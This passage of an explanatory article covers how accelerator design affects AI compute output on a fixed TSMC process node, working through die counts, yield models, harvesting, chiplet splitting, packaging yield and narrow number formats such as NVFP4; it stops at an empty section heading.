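# How better chip designs raise AI compute output on an unchanged manufacturing process, and what limits the gain

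## What determines how much AI compute a chip factory can produce?

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. The world's supply of AI computing power, or "compute", grows when factories make more accelerators or when designers get more computation from each piece of silicon. Better designs can increase supply from existing factories without a change in the manufacturing process. How much they can add depends on how a factory's output turns into compute.

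### From wafer to server

Most companies that design accelerators do not make them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. More than one company may also work on a design. For example, Google sets the overall architecture of the TPU, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC (You, Somala and Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, 2025).

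Designers have to commit early to a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as TSMC's N5 or N3 family. (The "5-nanometre" label does not correspond to the length of anything on the chip.) *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) explains that the factory supplies a process design kit, the information that lets engineers draw and check circuits for that process. The engineers decide what the chip should do, write an abstract model of its logic, and use software to turn the model into a physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip and ends at tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory for mask-making and first production.

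The masks work like stencils for light. The factory starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shine ultraviolet light through a mask, wash away part of the film and etch the uncovered material. They repeat the cycle with other masks and materials, through hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries complete transistors and the metal wiring that joins them.

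The wafer is then cut into dies, rectangular pieces that each hold one copy of the circuit. Some dies contain flaws and fail their tests. The share that works well enough to sell is called the yield. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts it at 50 to 85% for most dies on advanced nodes, with larger dies at the lower end.

A working die still needs memory beside it, because its arithmetic circuits would otherwise be idle much of the time for lack of data. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies and comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. HBM is the most expensive component of the accelerator. TSMC joins the logic dies and the HBM in one package, a step known as advanced packaging. It calls its version CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". If this step fails, both the logic die and the memory are scrapped. The finished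 accelerator goes onto a circuit board, which is installed in a server in a data-centre rack. Each accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Epoch AI assumes in its supply model that a logic wafer leaves the factory about ten weeks before the accelerators made from it are sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale.

### The output identity

Epoch AI uses this chain to work backwards from sales. It divides the number of accelerators by the number that one wafer could hold, by the die yield and by the packaging yield, and so estimates how many wafers the factory must have used. Run forwards, with a term for performance added, the same arithmetic gives a factory's output:

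*compute made per year = wafers per year × dies per wafer × yield × performance per die*

Yield here accounts for losses at both die testing and packaging. The equation is true by definition, so any disagreement is about how large its terms are and who can change them.

Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month and uses them to make Nvidia's H100, an accelerator released in 2022. The H100's die measures about 814 square millimetres, so roughly 60 whole dies fit on a wafer. If 70% of the dies pass their tests and 95% of those survive packaging, which are round numbers within the ranges that Epoch AI uses, each wafer yields about 40 accelerators. The factory therefore makes about 400,000 accelerators a month, or 4.8 million a year. Analysts usually express such totals in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the peak processing performance of one H100, so the factory's annual output is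 4.8 million H100-equivalents.

Now suppose that designers produce a new die with the same size and yield that performs a quarter more operations per second. Output rises to 6 million H100-equivalents a year from the same 10,000 wafers a month. The factory would have to process 12,500 wafers a month to match that with the old design. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 576,000 wafers of its 5-nanometre generation in the last quarter of 2025, for all customers and products. That is about 190,000 a month, around 20 times as many as the imaginary factory processes.

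Counting dies becomes awkward when they differ in size, or when one accelerator contains several. An accelerator with two dies and twice the performance looks like a great advance on the price list, but it uses up twice the silicon, and the wafer gives no more compute than before. The identity has an equivalent form that avoids this trap:

*compute made per year = good silicon area per year × performance density*

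Performance density is peak operations per second per square millimetre of die, at a stated number format (the number of bits that represent each number, and how the chip uses them). In the example, each wafer yields 40 good dies of 814 square millimetres, which make up about 32,600 of its roughly 70,700 square millimetres. The rest, more than half of the wafer's surface, is lost to the curved edge, where no whole die fits, and to dies that fail. Multiplying the monthly good area by the H100's performance density gives 400,000 H100-equivalents a month.

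*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) applies the area form to global production. It estimates that the AI chips produced in 2024 had the total area of 5.5 million H100s and an average performance density 0.9 times the H100's, or about 5 million H100-equivalents.

### Better designs, finer nodes and more wafers

The simplest way to raise output is to add wafers, but this requires new production lines or capacity that now makes phone and computer processors. Moving to a finer node lets each square millimetre of chip do more, but it requires a different process and usually different machines. According to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Extends Its 5nm Family With A New Enhanced-Performance N4P Node*, the stated gains from TSMC's 7-nanometre generation to N5 were around 1.8 times the transistor density and 15% more speed at the same power. The remaining option is to change the chip's design while keeping the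 same process node, and the resulting rise in compute is a fixed-node gain.

Headline comparisons between accelerators don't separate these factors. In April 2025 Dean forecast that Nvidia's Rubin accelerator would have about 2.4 times the performance of its predecessor, the B200. He attributed a factor of 1.2 to a larger area of silicon, 1.7 to the change of node and 1.1 to miscellaneous improvements. (The three multiply to 2.2, a little short of his total.) The larger area doesn't increase a factory's output of compute, because it comes out of the same wafers. Only the miscellaneous improvements, 10%, could count as a gain on a fixed node. The split is one forecaster's estimate, made before the chip existed, but it suggests that most of the improvement between generations can't be credited to design.

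An existing factory can make a better-designed chip without changing its process because the circuit pattern is in the masks. The machines deposit, expose, etch and clean according to the recipe for the node, and that recipe stays the same however well the chip multiplies matrices. The factory only has to swap in a new set of masks that obeys the same design rules. The designer bears most of the expense, which includes the engineers and the new masks. Whether the extra compute reaches customers also depends on supplies of packaging and memory, which the logic factory does not control.

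### What counts as the same node

A node can keep improving after its launch, and TSMC lists several improved versions of N5. N4 raised the density somewhat and entered volume production in 2022. N4P followed a year later with 11% more performance than N5. N4X added 6% in speed over N4P in exchange for somewhat more leakage (current that escapes through transistors when they are off), and N4C aims at lower cost. All four have design rules compatible with N5, so customers can reuse their existing layouts. TSMC has commercial reasons to work this way. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* points out that offering several versions within one development kit keeps expensive equipment in use for longer and lets customers reuse their circuit blocks.

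A family of related process versions is usually counted as one node. Epoch AI, for example, includes 4N and 4NP, the versions associated with Nvidia's accelerators, in the N5 family and prices B200 and B300 wafers on that basis. This is sensible because the versions share much of their technology, but it means that some of the gain counted as fixed-node comes from TSMC's process improvements. By TSMC's figures, the speed gains of N4P and N4X compound to about 18%, and WikiChip Fuse reports that N4 shrinks a die by about 6%. As a rough ceiling, a design that moved from plain N5 and captured all of these gains would deliver about 25% more performance per unit of area without any architectural change, which is far less than a doubling but more than twice Dean's 10%.

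Gains can't always be credited to either the chip design or the manufacturing process alone. In what TSMC calls "design-technology co-optimization", engineers tune the process and the basic circuit elements together. N4's 6% shrink, for example, came from changes to the design rules and to the standard cells, the small ready-drawn logic blocks from which designers assemble a chip. N3X, a version of the 3-nanometre family, is another example. Designers can make a cell faster by giving its transistors more fins, the raised strips of silicon that carry the current, but the cell then takes up more room. N3X transistors are fast enough that a designer who had needed the bigger cells can switch to smaller ones, keep the same speed and save 9% of the area. This saving requires both the N3X process and a redrawn chip.

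The effects of redesign and of the manufacturing process can be separated more cleanly in an older pair of processes, N7 and its enhanced version, N6. According to TSMC, a customer who sends an existing N7 layout to be made on N6 keeps the same die size and gains only yield, which improves because N6 needs fewer masks. A customer who draws a new layout also gets a smaller die. The difference between the two results is a reasonable measure of what redesign added, though even here TSMC supplied the denser cells.

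### What "compute" measures

So far, compute has meant peak operations per second, the rate a chip could reach if its arithmetic units were never idle. That rate depends heavily on the number format. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the throughput. A designer who adds an 8-bit mode to a 16-bit chip can therefore advertise twice the operations per second, each on numbers half as long.

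Bit-weighted units correct for this. Total processing performance (TPP), a measure that appears in US export controls, multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, the figure Dean uses to define his H100-equivalent. Its TPP is the same at 8 bits, where it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long. You et al. instead use each chip's highest rating in any format of 8 bits or more. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so adding an 8-bit mode to a chip that had none doubles its score under their definition but leaves its TPP unchanged. Adding a 4-bit mode raises neither measure, although it would make a large difference to a user whose model runs well at 4 bits.

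Neither unit measures useful work. Dean considers TPP most relevant to training and a strong proxy for inference, the running of finished models, but he uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI research agents a company could run. Jason Li of Epoch AI has built an index of inference performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares hardware by its memory and the links between chips as well as its arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

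The index models a task with about 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) already in memory and about 1,000 new ones added per request, according to a Russian trade-press account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). It estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at once. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 matches eight H200s. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation and the H200 to the preceding Hopper generation. Both are made within the N5 process family, so the comparison is directly relevant to gains on an unchanged process. Dean's figures imply that a Blackwell accelerator contains about twice as much silicon as a Hopper one, so the advantage per square millimetre is about fourfold. By the same figures, the B200 has 2.5 times the H100's peak 16-bit performance, but only 1.25 times as much per square millimetre.

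Nearly the same design change can thus count as a fixed-node gain of 25% or of 300%. The larger figure should be discounted somewhat, because part of the gain comes from memory made in other factories. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, while an H200 has 141. The index is also a calculation that leaves out software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. NVIDIA reports an even higher ratio from a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up to 20 times as many simultaneous coding agents as the H200. But that figure is per megawatt of electricity, so it cannot be used in the output identity, where the scarce quantity is silicon.

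## How do die size and defects decide how many working chips a wafer gives?

A wafer with room for about 60 H100 dies gives about 40 finished accelerators, assuming round-number yields. Geometry determines how many dies fit, and the number of finished accelerators then depends mainly on defects. Designers influence both numbers because they choose the die's size and whether it can still work with a defect.

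### How many dies fit on a wafer

Engineers often estimate the number of whole dies on a wafer with this formula:

*dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)*

Here *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *A* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. This overcounts the dies, because rectangles can't fill a circle and the partial dies along the edge can't be sold. The second term, which is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, corrects for this by subtracting one die for every diagonal's length of edge.

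For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die, the formula gives 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65 dies. For a 400 mm² die it gives 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143, which is more than twice as many. The edge wastes 27% of the wafer with the larger die and 19% with the smaller one. At 100 mm², about the size of a phone processor, the loss is only 9%.

The formula is an approximation. In *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, de Vries (2005) tested several versions against exact counts and fitted coefficients that make them more accurate. Wafers also have a rim that the factory can't use. Epoch AI allows 3 mm for it, which lowers the estimate for the H100's 814 mm² die from about 63 dies per wafer to about 60. Factories usually put test structures in the narrow lanes between dies, but according to Semiconductor Digest these structures sometimes take up whole die sites, which uses more of the wafer when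 the dies are large.

### From defects to yield

Leachman's *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (2014) defines a defect as any physical anomaly that makes a circuit fail, such as a particle that shorts two wires or a pinhole in an insulator. The simplest yield model assumes that defects are points, that every defect causes a fault, and that the defects' positions are independent of one another (MIT OpenCourseWare manufacturing lecture).

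Suppose that a wafer of area *W* has *n* defects. The chance that a particular defect misses a particular die is 1 − A/W, so the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − A/W)ⁿ. If *D* is the defect density, the average number of defects per square centimetre, then *n* equals *DW*. When the wafer is much larger than the die, the expression comes very close to

*Y = e^(−AD)*

This is the Poisson yield model. *AD* is the average number of defects per die, and *Y* is the share of dies that have none. The approximation changes the result little, even for large dies. For an 8 cm² die at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the original expression gives 44.7% and the exponential gives 44.9%.

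Under this model, doubling the area of a die squares its yield. At the same defect density, a 4 cm² die yields 67%, so an 8 cm² die yields 0.67 squared, or 45%. Leachman also points out that the defect densities of the manufacturing steps add up to *D*, so removing a step raises the yield, especially for large dies. Removing a step that caused 0.005 defects per square centimetre would give 4% more good 8 cm² dies but only 0.5% more good 1 cm² dies.

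### Why clustered defects do less damage

In practice defects tend to cluster, which makes the Poisson model underestimate the yield of large dies. One defect is enough to ruin a die, so when several land on the same die, more of the others have none. A drawing in UMBC's *Economics*, a university lecture on chip testing, compares two wafers with 22 chips each, where 12 chips work if the defects are spread out and 17 work if they are clustered.

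The same thing happens when the defects vary from wafer to wafer. Suppose half the wafers have no defects and the other half have 0.2 per square centimetre, for an average of 0.1. An 8 cm² die yields 100% on the clean wafers and 20% on the others, or 60% overall. If every wafer had 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the die would yield 45%.

B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs dealt with this by treating the defect density as a quantity that varies and averaging the Poisson yield over its distribution. If the distribution is a triangle that runs from zero to 2*D* and peaks at *D*, the result is the Murphy model:

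*Y = [(1 − e^(−AD))/(AD)]²*

A gamma distribution, which can take a wider range of shapes, leads to the negative binomial model:

*Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)*

The cluster parameter, *α*, is small when defects cluster strongly. According to Leachman, a value of 5 closely matches the Murphy model, and a value of about 10 is practically the same as Poisson. The negative binomial model can be the most accurate choice for large dies, but only if the factory has enough data to estimate *α*. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) and *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) use the negative binomial to model the cost of chips made of several dies.

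The choice of yield model matters less on a mature process. For an 8 cm² die at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the Poisson model gives a yield of 45%, Murphy's model gives 47%, and the negative binomial model with *α* = 2 gives 51%. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, which is more typical of a process that is still improving, the three models give 9%, 14% and 21%.

None of these formulas covers systematic losses, such as those from equipment that drifts out of adjustment or uneven films near the wafer's edge. Leachman represents these losses with a separate factor that multiplies the random yield. In an example from 755 wafers, the average die yield was 43%, while the best position on the wafer, where systematic problems should have been absent, reached 57%. After correcting for luck, Leachman estimated that random defects alone would have given a yield of 52%, which implies a systematic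 factor of 0.83. Leachman and Neil Berglund surveyed factories at five companies in 2002 and 2003 and found systematic losses about as large as random ones. The proportion may differ on today's much newer processes, but yields calculated from defect density alone are likely to be somewhat too high.

### One large die or two small ones

A wafer holds about 65 dies of 800 mm², and at 0.1 defects per square centimetre the Poisson model predicts that 45% of them, about 29, will be flawless. If the designer splits the same circuit into two dies of 400 mm², the wafer holds about 143 dies, of which 67%, about 96, will be flawless. These make 48 pairs, so the wafer gives 65% more chips. Better use of the wafer's edge contributes a factor of 1.11 to this gain, and better yield contributes 1.49.

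Splitting the die raises yield only if the factory tests the halves before joining them. If it paired untested halves at random, both would have to be good, and the chance of that is 0.67 squared, the same as the yield of the large die. With testing, splitting helps because a defect ruins 400 mm² of silicon instead of 800 mm².

### Selling dies with faulty blocks

Most large accelerators don't need a flawless die. A GPU does most of its arithmetic in many identical blocks, so the manufacturer can switch off a faulty block and sell the rest, a practice called harvesting. NVIDIA's full H100 die has 144 of these blocks, which the company calls streaming multiprocessors. The main server version has 132 enabled, and a plug-in card version has 114. Both use five of the six possible memory stacks and 50 of the 60 megabytes of shared cache, so the product can also work despite some faults outside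 the arithmetic blocks.

The benefit depends on how much of the die a designer can protect in this way. Cerebras, which builds wafer-sized chips, estimates in *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) that caches, memory controllers and internal wiring take up as much as half of a chip. If an 800 mm² die can tolerate any defect in half its area and none in the other half, its yield rises from 45% to 67%, and the wafer gives 43 working dies instead of 29. Each die runs only 132 of its 144 blocks, even if it has no defects, so compute per wafer rises by 37% while the number of working dies rises by 49%.

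Twelve spare blocks are far more than random defects seem to require. In this example, fewer than 1% of dies have three or more defects among their arithmetic blocks. NVIDIA may have wanted protection against clustered defects and poor early yields, or a margin for blocks that work but are slow or draw too much power. Enabling some of the spare blocks could increase output. A version with 140 blocks enabled would perform 6% more operations per second than one with 132, at the same clock speed and without any new masks.

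Cerebras takes redundancy much further. Its WSE-3 measures 46,225 mm² and occupies most of a wafer. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, it would have 46 defects on average, and its Poisson chance of being flawless is about 1 in 10²⁰. To tolerate defects, Cerebras divides the chip into 970,000 cores of about 0.05 mm² each, of which 900,000 are active. When a core is faulty, the system routes data around it and uses a spare. The current version, the WSE-3 Turbo, has the same area and number of active cores, according to Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*.

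By Cerebras's calculation, a wafer of H100-sized dies loses 361 mm² of silicon to faulty cores, while the WSE-3 loses 2.2 mm², or 164 times less. But 361 mm² is only about 0.6% of the silicon in those dies, so the share of the wafer in use is a better comparison. The WSE-3 has 93% of its cores active, covering 61% of the wafer's surface, while the harvested 800 mm² dies in the example above use 45%. Cerebras could therefore get about a third more active silicon from each wafer if all its chips worked. However, the company acknowledges that even fault-tolerant chips won't yield close to 100%, and at a yield of 74% the advantage would disappear.

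### The reticle limit and the cost of splitting

A lithography machine prints a wafer in separate exposures, each no larger than 26 by 33 mm. This reticle limit caps an ordinary die at 858 mm², and the H100's die takes up 95% of that area. Cerebras exceeds the limit by wiring neighbouring exposures together instead of cutting them apart, but most companies that want more silicon in one accelerator have to join separate dies in a package.

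Designers use several dies for two reasons. The first is to build a larger accelerator than the reticle limit allows. Nvidia's B200, for example, joins two dies of about 800 mm² each, so its yield per die is no better than a single large chip's. The second is to improve yield by replacing a large die with smaller ones, and only this increases the number of working circuits per wafer.

When a die is split, the halves must exchange data that used to travel over short wires within one die, so each half needs extra circuits along its border to send and receive signals. *ChipletPart* (2025), a method for deciding how to divide a design, weighs this overhead against the better yield of small dies. It also accounts for how well the dies fill the exposure field. Two 400 mm² dies fit in one exposure, so the lithography machines lose no time. With one 500 mm² die per exposure, more than 40% of the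 field would be empty, and each wafer would need more exposures.

The table compares three ways to build a chip with 800 mm² of useful circuits. It assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre and the Poisson model, and excludes packaging losses. In the last column, each die can tolerate defects in half its area.

| Design of the chip | Whole dies per wafer | Chips per wafer from flawless dies | Chips per wafer with harvesting |
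|---|---|---|---|
| One 800 mm² die | 65 | 29 | 43 |
| Two 400 mm² dies, no area for links | 143 | 48 | 59 |
| Two 440 mm² dies, each with 40 mm² of links | 129 | 42 | 52 |

When only flawless dies count, links that add 10% to each die's area reduce the advantage of splitting from 65% to 43%. With harvesting, the advantage is 19%. Harvesting and splitting both limit the damage from one defect, so a designer who already uses one gains less from the other. If the links added 25% to each die's area, the split version would have no advantage over a harvested large die.

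### Packaging yield

The dies still have to survive packaging. For a simple chip, *Chiplet Actuary* multiplies the yields of the wafer, the die, the package and the final test. According to the paper, multiplication isn't enough when a package contains several dies, because the manufacturing flow is more complicated. A die that fails its test before assembly wastes only its own silicon, but a bad connection made late in assembly can ruin every good part already in the package.

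A package with more parts is also more likely to fail. If each part attached correctly 99% of the time, 94% of packages with one logic die and five memory stacks would survive assembly, compared with 90% of packages with two logic dies and eight stacks.

Epoch AI estimates yields of 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S, the established TSMC packaging that Nvidia used for its Hopper generation. Blackwell needed a newer form, CoWoS-L, which joins the dies with small silicon bridges. Its yields were low until a change to the masks fixed the problem in late 2024. Epoch AI's *B200 cost breakdown* still uses a range of 65 to 95% for CoWoS-L yield. These are outside estimates, since neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes the figures.

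At the lower end of that range, packaging failures could cancel the benefit of splitting. Suppose the single 800 mm² die has a packaging yield of 97%. With harvesting, the wafer gives 42 finished chips. The version with two 440 mm² dies starts with enough usable dies for 52 chips, so it needs a packaging yield of at least 81% to match that. Two dies of this size would probably be easier to package than Blackwell's much larger pair, so splitting could still give more chips, but the gain would be smaller than the die yields alone suggest.

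When packaging fails, losing the memory can be more serious than losing the logic dies. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that packaging failures add about $1,000 to the cost of each good B200 (range $420 to $1,700), compared with about $900 for its two logic dies. At a packaging yield of 80%, a company must buy 25% more HBM than it ships, and every failed package uses up memory that could have gone into another accelerator.

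### What is known about TSMC's yields

TSMC doesn't publish the yields of its customers' chips, but it has sometimes disclosed defect densities. *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) reported from a TSMC graph that N5 had 0.10 to 0.11 defects per square centimetre in August 2020. TSMC expected the figure to fall below 0.10 the next quarter. The older N7 process had 0.09 three quarters after high-volume production began. Cutress suggested that N5 benefited from extreme-ultraviolet lithography, because one step can replace four older ones, which leaves fewer chances to create a defect.

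N5 has probably improved since then, because its enhanced versions have been in volume production for years. But in January 2025 Cerebras still used a "reported" defect density of 0.001 per square millimetre for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which is again 0.1 per square centimetre and may just be the 2020 figure repeated.

The public evidence on defects in the N3 family compares it with other processes but doesn't show how many large N3 dies work. In April 2025, TSMC showed defect-density curves for four generations, from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes how the curves compare but gives no absolute values. Defects fell fastest on N5 and N4 early on. TSMC said that the newer N2 process had fewer defects than N3 at the same stage, and that high volumes and a wide variety of products speed up improvement.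 A year later, with N2 in mass production, TSMC said that N2's yield was improving faster than N3's had, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026).

Yield figures for large dies are estimates. Epoch AI's cost model for the B200 assumes that 40 to 70% of the chip's dies work, with 60% most likely. The only estimate for N3 is Epoch AI's general range of 50 to 85% for advanced nodes.

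The central estimate for the B200 is consistent with the disclosed defect density for N5. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, only 45% of 800 mm² dies would be free of defects, but 60% would work if harvesting protected about a third of the die's area. A density of 0.064 with no harvesting would give the same yield, so we can't use the estimate to work out how much N5 has improved since 2020.

### How much more a wafer can give

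A larger die raises the performance of each chip but does not by itself raise the compute from a wafer, and in the worked example it lowers the total. Cerebras advertises that its wafer-sized WSE-3 Turbo has 56 times the compute of Nvidia's B300. But a B300 uses two dies, and at a 60% yield a wafer provides enough working dies for about 19 B300s. The advertised advantage per wafer is therefore about threefold, before packaging losses. The difference in active silicon is only about a third, so size explains little of this advantage. The rest must come from the design of the cores or from the way each company counts operations.

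Smaller dies are not always better. Two small dies need links between them and may have to duplicate circuits that a large die needs only once. If the extra area is large enough, the large die gives more compute per wafer. Data also moves faster within a die than between dies, so a large chip may do more useful work than two small ones with the same peak performance.

Yield has a firmer limit because it can't exceed 100%. Output is proportional to yield, so improving it can multiply output by at most 1/*Y*, where *Y* is the current yield. Small dies on a mature process have little left to gain. For example, a 100 mm² phone processor at 0.1 defects per square centimetre already yields about 90%, which leaves a possible gain of 11%.

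Large accelerators have more room to improve yield. Epoch AI's central estimate of a 60% yield for the B200's dies implies a ceiling of 1.67 times current output, and its range of 40% to 70% implies a ceiling between 1.4 and 2.5 times. Switching on every block of a die like the H100's would add up to another 9%. No factory will reach these ceilings. If TSMC halved the defect density from 0.1 to 0.05, the yield of the harvested 800 mm² die would rise from 67% to 82%, and output would rise by 22%. Most of that gain would come from the factory, since the design would be the same. A designer can get a similar improvement by protecting more of the die against defects, but each such gain brings the yield closer to 100% and leaves less room for the next design to improve it.

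## How can a new design get more computation from the same silicon?

When the number of good dies per wafer is fixed, designers can raise output only by getting more operations per second from each square millimetre. They can shrink the circuits that do the arithmetic, shrink everything else to make room for more of those circuits, skip unnecessary work, or run the same circuits faster. All of these have drawbacks, and several give a gain that can't be repeated.

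### The area and power budgets

AI models do most of their arithmetic by multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. An accelerator does this in matrix units, blocks of thousands of multipliers and adders. The rest of the die holds memory, control logic and links to other chips. In the first TPU, which Google put into its data centres in 2015, arithmetic took up 30% of the die, data buffers 37%, external connections 10% and control 2% (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*).

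On paper, shrinking a chip's supporting circuits can raise peak performance slightly more than shrinking its matrix units. Suppose that matrix units fill 30% of a die. If a designer doubles their density and keeps their area the same, peak performance doubles. If the designer instead doubles the density of everything else, those circuits shrink from 70% of the die to 35%. The matrix units can then expand to 65%, which raises peak performance by a factor of 65/30, or about 2.17.

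The supporting circuits may have to grow, however, because more matrix units need more data. If they must grow in step with performance, a die whose matrix units are twice as dense can deliver only 1.18 times the original performance (*P*, where 0.15*P* + 0.70*P* = 1). If everything else is twice as dense instead, the die can deliver 1.54 times the original performance (0.30*P* + 0.35*P* = 1).

| What becomes twice as dense | Peak performance if supporting circuits need no extra capacity | Peak performance if they must grow in step |
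|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | 2.00× | 1.18× |
| Everything else | 2.17× | 1.54× |
| Both | 4.33× | 2.00× |

Real chips probably fall between the two columns, since control logic hardly needs to grow but buffers and wiring often do.

Accelerators also have a power limit. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and uses one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, even if it has room for more multipliers. When power is the limit, a new design can therefore add compute by using less energy per operation. If the chip has power to spare, saving area adds compute by making room for more multipliers.

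### Narrower numbers

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. To multiply two such numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the significands, which are the mantissas with an implied leading 1. Much as in long multiplication, the circuit combines every bit of one significand with every bit of the other, so its area grows roughly with the square of the significand's width.

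Google designed bfloat16, a 16-bit format with more exponent bits and fewer mantissa bits than the standard FP16. Its multipliers are about half the size of FP16 multipliers and an eighth the size of 32-bit ones, according to Wang and Kanwar (2019) in *BFloat16*. A multiplier pairs each mantissa bit of one number with each mantissa bit of the other, and counting these pairs gives nearly the same ratios, with 64 for bfloat16, 121 for FP16 and 576 for the 32-bit format. Google could shorten the mantissa because its neural networks were far more sensitive to the size of the exponent.

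When a chip uses a narrower number format, a complete matrix unit shrinks less than its multipliers do. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) modelled units for MXFP8 and NVFP4, an 8-bit and a 4-bit format that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support. At the same throughput, the 4-bit unit needed 54% of the area and 55% of the energy of the 8-bit unit. The number of bit pairs to multiply falls from 16 to 4, but the unit must still add up the products in a wider format so that rounding errors don't accumulate. Storing these running totals in fewer bits also saves area. In a model of a small matrix unit, *MIAO* (2026) found that cutting the totals' mantissas from seven bits to five saved 12.7% of the area, while cutting their exponents from eight bits to five saved only 2.6%.

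Narrower numbers also help the rest of the die, because halving the number of bits lets the same wires and buffers carry twice as many numbers. The designer can then double the arithmetic without enlarging the circuits that feed it. This gives the full factor of two, as in the last row of the table, where supporting circuits grow in step with the arithmetic.

Most accelerators must still support wider formats for work that needs them, so designers try to share hardware between formats. *DHFP-PE* (2026) describes a multiplier that handles one pair of 4-bit significands in 8-bit mode or two pairs of 2-bit significands in 4-bit mode. The 4-bit mode doubles the rate but uses only half of the multiplier's 16 bit-by-bit products. With more dedicated circuits, a chip can exceed this doubling. NVIDIA's GB200 does 4-bit arithmetic at twice its 8-bit rate, and the GB300 at three times.

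A different encoding can save area without reducing the number of bits. Floating-point adders are large because they must shift numbers into alignment before adding them. On an old 45-nanometre process, a 16-bit floating-point adder takes 1,360 square micrometres and a 16-bit integer adder takes 67, according to *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) by Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist. Chen and colleagues estimate from a model that a matrix unit for 8-bit and 4-bit integers needs 34% less area than one for floating-point numbers of the same widths, a saving that can be made only once. The 8-bit integers were also more accurate than 8-bit floating-point numbers in all 12 language models tested. The 4-bit integers were less accurate in all 12 unless the software first applied a transformation that spreads out extreme values.

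Designers can halve the number of bits only a few times. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Designers can also remove one bit at a time. *The AetherFloat Family* (2026) proposes an 8-bit format with a 3-bit significand instead of a 4-bit one. This change cut the area of a multiply-add circuit by 33% but reduced precision. The 33% excludes the circuits that convert numbers into and out of the format.

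### How block scaling makes four bits usable

Four bits can represent only 16 values. The 4-bit formats MXFP4 and NVFP4 both have one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, which allow the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The numbers in a language model cover a much wider range, so block scaling divides them into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. To recover a number, the chip multiplies its 4-bit value by the block's scale.

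MXFP4, an Open Compute Project standard, stores numbers in blocks of 32, each with an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, and its 8-bit scale can also take values between powers of two. This leaves the scale with less range, so NVFP4 adds a 32-bit scale for the whole array. MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 uses 4.5, including the block scales.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 6.8 and another is 1.2. The largest 4-bit value is 6, so the scale should be about 6.8/6, or 1.13. MXFP4 has to round this up to 2 to avoid overflow. Dividing by 2 gives 3.4 and 0.6, which round to 3 and 0.5, and the chip recovers 6.0 and 1.0. The values 4 and 6 go unused in this block. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.125, so the two numbers round to 6 and 1, and the chip recovers 6.75 and 1.125. The error falls from 12% to less than 1% for the larger number and from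 17% to 6% for the smaller one.

Applying the scales takes little extra arithmetic. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the matrix units add up the products within a block before scaling the sum, so they scale once for every 16 or 32 products. Designers are still refining these formats. For example, NVFP4's block scale has an unneeded sign bit, and *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes using that bit to widen the scale's range.

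Some parts of a model need more than four bits of precision. NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in NVFP4, and it scored 62.58% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for a version trained in 8 bits. But training failed when every linear layer (the layers that do most of the matrix multiplication) used 4-bit numbers, so NVIDIA kept 16% of those layers in bfloat16. If they do 16% of the arithmetic, a GB200 computes all the linear layers 2.7 times as fast as it would in bfloat16 alone, compared with four times as fast at its 4-bit peak. Eight-bit arithmetic would already be twice as fast as bfloat16, so going from 8 bits to 4 adds about 35% instead of 100%. NVIDIA's later tests suggest that fewer layers needed the extra precision, which would make the gain larger.

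### Matrix instructions

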